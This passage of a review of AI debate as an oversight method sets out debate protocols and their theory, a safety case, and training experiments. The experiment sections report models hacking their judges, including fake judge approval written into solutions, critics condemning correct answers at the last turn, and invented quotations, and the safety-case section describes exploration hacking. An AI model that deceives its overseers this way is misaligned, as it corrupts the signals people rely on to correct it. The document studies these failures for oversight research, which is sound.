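The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because its perfect debaters can always find the false claim. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

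### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that obfuscation no longer pays. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one. He only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
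2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the main claim.
5. Alice gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
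6. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat with that subclaim as the main claim and higher stakes.
7. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. On average, Alice's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

where the direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weights depend on how stable an argument the designers require. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

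Suppose the question is whether most of 12 studies support a drug, and eight of them do. If two of those eight, picked at random, are flawed, the majority is always lost, even though each of the eight has only a 1/4 chance of being flawed. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 4. If the conclusion instead needed all 12 studies to be right, one flawed study picked at random would overturn it, and ρ would be 12. A long proof in which every step must hold is unstable for the same reason.

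With d rounds of subclaims, the weights are 1/ρ^(d+1) for the opening reward, then 1/ρ^d, and so on up to 1 for the judge's check. For the drug question with one round of subclaims, they are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice answers "yes", which is true, and Bob chooses between honesty and two ways of lying:

| What Bob does | Opening reward | Comparison of Bob's estimates | Judge's check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
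| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Says 20%, then rates each supporting study at 80% to match | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth. If he lies at the start, he has to either contradict himself later or give the judge a false estimate to correct, and either way he loses more than the lie saved him.

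Now suppose Alice lies by claiming that a program has no bugs, when one of its 100 functions contains a bug that neither debater can find. Bob can defeat her argument without finding the bug. He is sure that exactly one function is faulty, so he gives a 0% probability that the program is bug-free and a 99% probability that each function is. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a function and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero.

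This also makes the protocol reject some true claims. If the program has no bugs but Alice's argument depends on all 100 functions, Bob can give the same estimates. Alice then gains 0.01 from the judge's check, far below the 0.0625 that a stable argument would guarantee her, and her gain shrinks as the number of functions grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true from false claims when the argument is unstable. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a computer-checkable language and use debate for the rest.

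### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. And for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. (An earlier version defined stability differently and had an error in this theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.)

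Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. If each of the two conditions fails on no more than a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, her error rate is below 5ε. For this bound to guarantee an error rate below 5% when ρ = 4, each condition can fail on only one question in 1,600 with a single round of subclaims, and only one in about 410,000 with five rounds.

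Bob's computation is another difficulty, because the bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, but the factor is already about 69 billion when q is 12. The proof also constructs Bob through a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run that procedure on questions that require debate. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but ordinary training has to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best reply.

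The protocol does improve the training signal for stable arguments. In the older form of debate, if Bob cannot locate the flaw and picks one of q subclaims at random in each of d rounds, he finds it about once in q^d debates. With 12 subclaims and five rounds, that is once in 248,832. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, or about 1,000 if ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob plays close to his best reply. In the drug example, Alice's reward was more than three times as high against a Bob who lied badly as against an honest one, so a high reward may mean only that Bob is weak.

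### A protocol that checks subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives simpler rules that cover the same class of problems and make honesty a dominant strategy. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge decides the last one.

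Suppose Alice falsely claims that eight of the 12 studies support the drug, when at most six do. At least two of her eight claims are false, so Bob can pick one at random, without knowing which studies are flawed, and have at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. If she claims only seven supporting studies, a single false claim could create the majority. That argument has a sensitivity of seven, which exceeds the limit of four, so she loses without any check.

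Over d rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate often enough makes catching it close to certain. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time, because it would need on the order of ρ^d judgements to find the flaw reliably.

The theorem identifies the best strategy, but a learner may take a long time to discover it. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a lie may be caught only once in 1,024 debates. At that rate, if a trainer ran eight debates on the same false answer, Alice would win all eight more than 99% of the time, and the group would provide no signal. The trainer would have to repeat each debate thousands of times or restrict Alice to shorter, more stable arguments. The paper contains no training experiment.

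### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with a version of prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions that came with passages of several thousand words. Two copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters played the prover and the estimator. Larger commercial models took the place of the judge and labelled the subclaims as true or false.

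The rewards differed from those in the theory. The estimator learned directly from the labels, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover's reward depended on finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and on reaching correct answers. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, for up to 100 iterations, so the prover received at most about 20 updates.

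Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also changed little during training, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

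The abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or "collapse into non-informative equilibria", and Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. Their data support the simpler explanation that the prover hardly changed and so did not converge to any strategy. The limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no measure of obfuscation, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

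The result does show that the protocol's incentives can work only once the models have a minimum level of ability. If the prover's subclaims are incoherent and the estimator can't tell true ones from false ones, the rewards are mostly noise. The training curves are then flat, as they would be after successful convergence. Comparing the trained model with its starting version helps to distinguish this failure from convergence, because a model that has learned to debate should have changed.

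### Learning what the judge will accept

Equilibrium results usually assume that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to each argument, but in training they have to learn this. Lechner and colleagues model the learning as a series of questions. For each question, a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a critic replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one the judge is using, and they never see the correct answers. The measure of success is the number of questions the proposer answers wrongly.

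One of their examples shows how agreement between the debaters can keep the proposer from learning. The same yes-or-no question comes up T times, and the proposer has two possible arguments. With the sound argument, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever the critic says. With the unsound one, the judge accepts whatever answer the critic gives. Suppose the critic always endorses the proposer's answer. With probability 1/4, the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, in which case it wins every debate and never has a reason to change. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4, even though the proposer loses no more than 1.5 debates on average.

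A critic that always objects solves the problem, because the proposer then loses until it finds both the correct answer and the sound argument. This takes 1.5 losses on average.

If designers score critics by their losses against the strongest possible proposer, every critic loses every debate, so all strategies tie, even endorsing the proposer's answer. Lechner and colleagues therefore score critics by regret, which here counts only the losses that the critic could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the proposer's regret plus the critic's.

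### When cooperating debaters learn faster

Even with regret as the objective, Lechner and colleagues found a case where opposed debaters can keep making mistakes that cooperating debaters would avoid. It has two kinds of question:

- A special question, e, has an unknown answer, either 0 or 1. The judge's verdict on e is always correct, whatever the debaters argue.
- Every numbered question (1, 2, 3 and so on) has the answer 0, and the debaters know this. For each one, one of two arguments proves the answer, but the debaters don't know which. If the proposer uses the other argument, the critic can make the judge say 1.

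Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They answer 0 to every numbered question, guess the first time they see e, and use the judge's verdict from then on.

An opposed proposer faces a critic that refutes it whenever possible. If each numbered question is new, the proposer has to guess which argument works, so it loses half of these debates despite giving the right answer. No strategy avoids this, so the proposer's worst-case regret is T/2 over T questions. A proposer that ignores the verdicts on e and guesses afresh each time has the same worst-case regret, so its strategy is optimal by this standard. Yet if every question is e, it answers half of them wrongly for as long as the debates continue.

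This is weaker than the paper's summary, which describes learning in such cases as impossible for opposed debaters. A proposer that guesses e once and remembers the verdict has the same worst-case regret as the forgetful one and makes at most one mistake. The objective permits this proposer but doesn't favour it over the forgetful one. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably find it, because on e the correct answer always wins and the wrong one always loses.

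Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate is promising and neglected. But in their model, cooperation means both debaters try to minimise the number of wrong answers, which neither the debaters nor the trainer can observe. The trainer would need a reward that gives the debaters this goal, and rewarding agreement could protect a shared falsehood.

### How the judge's errors multiply

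Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers, even when the debaters cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. In debate, a learner that would make d mistakes with a reliable judge can make on the order of k × d if the judge errs k times. Whenever d is finite, a randomised method keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16kd, so they need not grow faster than k × d.

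The multiplication happens because a single verdict may carry nearly all of the information. Suppose one question comes up repeatedly and the debaters have 40 possible arguments. If the answer is "no", the judge always says no, and if it is "yes", only one of the arguments makes the judge say yes. Each debate can test two arguments, so 20 debates are enough to find the answer. If the debaters alternate between the two answers while they search, they make ten mistakes.

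Now suppose the judge may err up to five times. The judge could wrongly say no the first five times that the decisive argument comes up, so the debaters have to test every argument six times. That takes 120 debates and results in 60 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues' proof implies that the expected number of mistakes is at least about 50 for any method.

These errors occur exactly where they do the most harm. A judge that errs at random is unlikely to produce this pattern, but one that is consistently biased against the decisive argument would.

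A large enough share of errors can also remove the signal completely. In another example, random arguments lead a reliable judge to the correct answer in three quarters of debates. If the judge instead gives the wrong answer in a random third of all debates, it is correct in only 2/3 × 3/4, or one half, of them. The verdicts still vary, but they contain no information about the answer, so the learner can only guess.

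### Honest debaters who forget how to refute lies

A learner can also lose a skill it once had. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that debaters might learn to be honest, "forget how to defend against dishonesty", and then lose to an opponent who happened to lie. They listed stable training near the equilibrium as an assumption behind debate.

The two-answer model shows how this could happen. Suppose that q, the chance that the truth wins a disagreement, is 0.8, and that both debaters have learned to give the true answer 99.9% of the time. They now disagree in only about 0.2% of debates, the only ones that reward a debater for refuting a false answer. Updates from the other 99.8% keep changing the same parameters and may gradually weaken this skill. If q falls below 0.5, the gradient reverses and false answers become more common. The debaters then get more practice at refuting them, so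 q may rise back above 0.5, which would make true answers more common again.

Such a cycle could occur even in a game where honesty is always the best strategy for a debater who can defend it. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the cycle comes from the game itself.

A developer who examined the models during an honest phase would find agreement and correct answers. The decline would show up earlier in q, but only if the developer measured q repeatedly during training rather than once at the start.

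### What a safety case would need to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has learned to be honest through debate. It relies on the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other strategy that it could learn. They divide this claim into three parts:

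- Models with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium. The evidence would be a mathematical proof about the protocol.
- Training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater. The evidence would be that further training brings smaller and smaller gains and that the answers look reasonable.
- This local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

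The third part is the hardest to establish. A mediocre stable state in backgammon also resists small changes, so a flat reward curve cannot rule one out. Buhl and colleagues point out that programs can efficiently compute equilibria for small leader-follower games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate is not such a game. They have no good evidence that training would avoid getting stuck at a poor local equilibrium.

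In the debate safety case, the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to hide it from people. Both debaters' rewards would then level off even though a better strategy exists. The safety case therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models are not passing up substantial reward.

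Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain such guarantees and call this a major gap. They suggest estimating what a trusted model could achieve by taking the best of many attempts, then checking that the trained model does at least as well. They also suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

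Freezing Alice resembles the attacks on Go programs, and in both cases a failed attack proves little. Under the older debate rules, Bob may fail because Alice's argument is obfuscated and he couldn't find the flaw with any realistic amount of training. An exploration guarantee also depends on the judge, because if the judge consistently rewards false answers, more thorough exploration only helps the debaters find them.

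## What happened when language models were trained to debate?

The first experiments on debate training assigned each debater an answer, which ruled out agreement. Later ones let the model choose its own answer, because the purpose of debate training is to improve answers. In these experiments, debaters agreed with each other, a critic won almost every debate, and rewards rose while the answers got worse.

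### Early experiments with assigned sides

In autumn 2023 the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which two copies of its model Claude 2 debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset. Each was reduced to two answers, one of them correct, and each copy argued for one answer. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments, including any quotations. A program checked the quotations against the passage. Neither debater saw the other's argument, because in earlier attempts the models had tended to ignore their opponents and lose coherence over several rounds. The judge scored each answer, and a debater's reward was its own answer's score minus the other's.

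Anthropic trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67% despite similar training, so the debates contained useful information. But the gain came from training the judge. Each accuracy figure averages over weaker and stronger debaters, and Anthropic found no strong link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. Accuracy was lower when one debater was stronger than the other, which supports matching them.

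Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did find such a link in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of question, again with assigned sides and a judge that could not read the story. Each debater gave two speeches and could use the second to reply to the opponent's first. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

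Arnesen and colleagues removed one source of noise. The debater assigned the correct answer tends to win, so comparing speeches from opposite sides partly rewards a debater for its assignment. If the correct side wins 77% of debates, the assignment alone accounts for 29% of the variance in wins and losses. To avoid this, they sampled two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, played both versions to the end, and trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

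In matches against versions from other stages of training, the model's win rate rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often when it read debates between two copies of the trained model than when it read debates between two copies of the starting model.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, which is called consultancy. This model became more persuasive too, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, whereas the consultant quoted fewer and mostly repeated its earlier quotations in its second speech. The researchers then tried a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned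 the first judge's quirks.

Refutation contributed little, although the theory of debate relies on each side exposing the other's errors. The judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, and 77% after reading a debate. Debates with one speech per side were as informative as debates with two. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

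These two experiments measured how well a judge chose between answers the experimenters had picked, so they could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

### When the debaters chose their own answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with another experiment from 2026, in which researchers trained a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to debate competition mathematics. These researchers also tried two-answer debates without assigned sides. The two copies of the model often gave essentially the same solution. They then agreed if the rules allowed it, and otherwise argued about superficial or irrelevant details. The researchers did not publish a count of how often this happened.

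An able model rarely produces a useful disagreement. If it answers 90% of questions correctly on average, two independent attempts at the same question will both be right or both be wrong at least 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the share is higher if some questions are harder than others). In those debates, a judge that must name a winner has to decide on something other than correctness.

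Kenton and colleagues tested a reward of this kind without any debate. They showed the judge two solutions by the same model to the same problem, and rewarded the preferred one with 1 and the other with 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognise a wrong one. But the model learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. If the model's accuracy is 73%, both solutions are right or both are wrong in at least 61% of pairs, so most of the rewards could not have taught the model which answer was right.

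The Qwen team therefore concentrated on proposer-critic debate, where the roles encourage disagreement. The same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both roles on the harder questions from MATH, a public dataset. The critic replied once to the proposal in the shorter version, while the longer version also let the proposer answer the critique and the critic reply again. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 questions, and the researchers calculated advantages separately for the two roles. They compared debate with consultancy and with training on ground truth, using one run of each.

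When the judge was a weak Llama model with eight billion parameters, the proposer's accuracy rose more under debate than under consultancy, but less than under ground truth. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, all the methods did about equally well. It could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so an opponent could do little to improve its judgments.

The critic learned to make the judge reject correct answers. It called proposals incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotive language, whatever their quality. In the longer debates, it learned to agree at first and then condemn the proposal in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps of the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly.

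Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. This can happen when J, a number from Rad and colleagues' analysis, is positive. J is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of the proposals are correct, the judge's verdict is right in only 28% of debates. But J is 0.15, so a correct answer still earns more reward than a wrong one on average.

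The harsh verdicts weaken the signal. On a question that the proposer solves half the time, this judge would reject all eight attempts in 34% of groups. A judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would give all eight attempts the same verdict in only 1% of groups.

The comparison between methods is tentative, since a single run can't show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. They did not test which parts of the set-up mattered and, in particular, had no run with an untrained critic.

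### Does the critic have to improve?

Arcadia Alignment studied this in July 2026 without updating any model. Its stand-in for training was best-of-N sampling, which generates several attempts and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Like training, this makes high-scoring outputs more common. It worked as follows:

1. The proposer wrote 50 solutions to a question. The critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and in some debates the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique.
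2. The judge scored every resulting debate by the probability that the solution was correct.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculated the average score it would receive if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
4. They then calculated how often the proposer would end up with a correct solution if it drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest score from step 3.

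No further sampling is needed to vary m and n. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance that best-of-n selects the one ranked r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and n = 1, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, one of the top five is selected 65% of the time. The researchers could therefore strengthen the proposer alone or together with the critic. The method is expensive, requiring about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

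The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. The main test had only 28 questions. Ten were programming problems, and the rest were visual puzzles or proofs in the computer-checkable language Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet usually failed but sometimes solved.

Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the proposer's scores but lowered its accuracy, which is judge hacking. With an ordinary, unselected critic, stronger selection raised accuracy. When the critic used the best of ten critiques, the proposer's accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary critic in all three subjects. A test on 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general pattern.

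Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless, because its method could easily miss a small benefit:

- If the critic chooses among only a few critiques, it cannot change the ranking of the solutions much.
- If it chooses among many, the result depends on a few extreme critiques, so the estimate becomes noisier just as the effect might become larger.
- If the proposer chooses among only a few solutions, even a perfect judge can't raise its accuracy much.

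The questions may also have been too easy once the debate included a critic. A better critic might help only after the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

Results varied across the ten programming problems. On five of them, better critiques raised accuracy because they more often identified an input on which the program failed. On another, where even the best critiques could not identify such an input, selection lowered accuracy.

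One of the five shows how selection can favour a flawed argument. The task is to find how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In one small case, the network is three points in a row and the walker starts in the middle. The program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave the value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The judge was right that the program was wrong, but the critique that persuaded it also contained a mistake.

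A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment on the study, compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably. Picking out the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with rebuttals. So in these tests, extra critiques helped mostly by making the judge's score for each solution less noisy.

Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that best-of-N has another limit. It treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question can't carry over to the next. Training allows this, and Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily. When they trained on a judge's verdicts, rewards on new questions stayed close to rewards on the training questions. The gap was much larger when they trained on ground truth. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions,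 whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

The two studies also reach different conclusions about whether a fixed critic is enough. Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary training runs and found them no better than having no critic, so they conclude that the critic must be trained too. This may be because a model has a whole training run to learn what a fixed critic misses, much as the game-playing model in SPIRAL learned to exploit a fixed opponent. But Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these runs, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

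### Training Gemini with a short-spoken critic

The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the largest test so far of debate as a training method. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved 67% of the test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it.

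Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write comments approving its own work in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

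One of these solutions was for a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile while the boss adds nine letters during the day. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may arrive later or may already be finished. The model then wrote lines for the critic and the judge saying that the logic was sound, and the judge accepted the solution.

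Debate training gave a higher peak:

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, proposer-critic debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without an opponent and training on ground truth. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. They also measured how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. The coefficient declined steadily without an opponent but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

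The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without an opponent, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The paper reports no run without an opponent at the lower rate, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

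### How word limits kept the game balanced

The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write, because in early runs a long-winded critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it went over. All three limits worked, with similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. However, a critic limited to so few words may not be able to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues believe that without such restrictions, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models.

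The limits did not make the critic honest. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Training produced the same behaviour with another prompt, which asked for the strongest case against the proposal. Some late critiques identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others complained about the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but each vote was worth an eighth of a point, so training could still reinforce them.

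The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model then hacked the judge very quickly when it had no opponent. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further, bringing accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

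The arguments got worse with the weaker judge. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and the proposer replied with accusations and capital letters. A longer debate can still help a judge even when both sides have learned to bluff.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. This is evidence that correct answers were easier to defend than false ones on these problems. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

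### Had the Gemini debaters reached the right answer or run out of signal?

Kenton and colleagues ran matches against opponents from up to 5% earlier or later in training, and the results show roughly when learning stopped. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear cycles, but they could have missed a slow one because the opponents were so close together in training. The proposer's accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through, which is some evidence that play had settled.

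It settled below what the model could achieve, since ground truth training reached a peak 2.6 points higher. A further experiment suggests that the judge was partly responsible. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge seldom changed its first impression.

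The task may have made persuasion harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a mistake can still end with the right number. Even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem itself. That removes some of the advantage debate is supposed to give a weak judge, who should only need to check one small claim.

### Why the Qwen critic misled its judge more

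The runs in which the model chose its own answers went wrong in different ways:

| Training run | What happened in the contest | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two-answer debate | Debaters gave similar answers, then agreed or argued over trivia | Not reported |
| Gemini, critic without a word limit | Critic won almost every debate | Not reported |
| Gemini, no opponent | Reward kept rising | Accuracy peaked, then fell |
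| Qwen, proposer-critic debate | Judge rejected more and more correct answers | Accuracy rose |
| Gemini, critic with a word limit | Neither side dominated for long | Accuracy rose and stayed near its peak |

In the Gemini runs without an opponent, the proposer's reward stopped tracking whether its answers were true, so its answers got worse. In the Qwen debates, this happened mainly to the critic's reward. Developers who use only the opening answers might accept that. But in self-play the same parameters learn both roles, so a model that learns to give better answers also practises persuading a judge to reject them.

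The Qwen team blamed the debate rules, under which the critic gains whenever the judge rejects an answer and also has the last word. The Gemini debates without a rebuttal had the same two rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why the Gemini judge held up better.

Kenton and colleagues point to how easy the questions were. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly, which they think is why the researchers limited it to 768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Easy questions also make honesty less rewarding for the critic. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, a critic that objects only to wrong answers can win at most 5% of debates, compared with 30% if the proposer is right 70% of the time. To win more than that, the critic has to get correct answers rejected.

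The length of the critiques probably mattered too. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or roughly 550 words, while the Gemini critic was limited to 150 words. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, a critic with unlimited space could overwhelm even the Gemini judge.

The judge's strength also explains some of the difference. The Llama judge deteriorated faster than the Qwen judge, and the Gemini critic bluffed more when its judge was weaker. But a strong judge only slowed the hacking. The Qwen judge was as capable as the debaters and almost perfect at the start, yet it gradually rejected more correct answers.

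Both teams varied the judge's strength, and Kenton and colleagues also varied the word limit, but neither reports varying only the difficulty of the questions. Training the Gemini model on easier problems would test that explanation. Limiting the Qwen model's critiques to 100 words during training would show how much their length contributed to its judge's decline.

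## Is agreement between copies of a model evidence that they are right?

Copies of a model often give the same answer, as the Qwen debaters did. The more often they make the same mistakes, the less their agreement should raise our confidence in the answer.

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and each of two debaters is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and the agreed answer is right in 94% of those. If each debater is instead wrong in 60% of the cases where the other is wrong, both are wrong in 12% of cases and both are right in 72%, so an agreed answer is right 86% of the time. If the debaters are identical, they always agree, and their answer is right 80% of the time, the same as for one debater alone.

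| When one debater errs, how often the other also errs | How often they agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 60% | 84% | 86% |
| 100% (identical debaters) | 100% | 80% |

Agreement becomes more common as it becomes less informative, so a high rate of agreement is not in itself a good sign.

### Why copies err together

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Their errors are still far from independent, because the same questions are hard for both. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 80%. When two copies agree, they are right 85% of the time overall, but on the hard fifth they are wrong 94% of the time.

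Adding more copies doesn't solve this. With a very large number of copies, the majority is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one, so the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single copy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule: as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. It also gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as little as that of n correlated ones:

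effective number of voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

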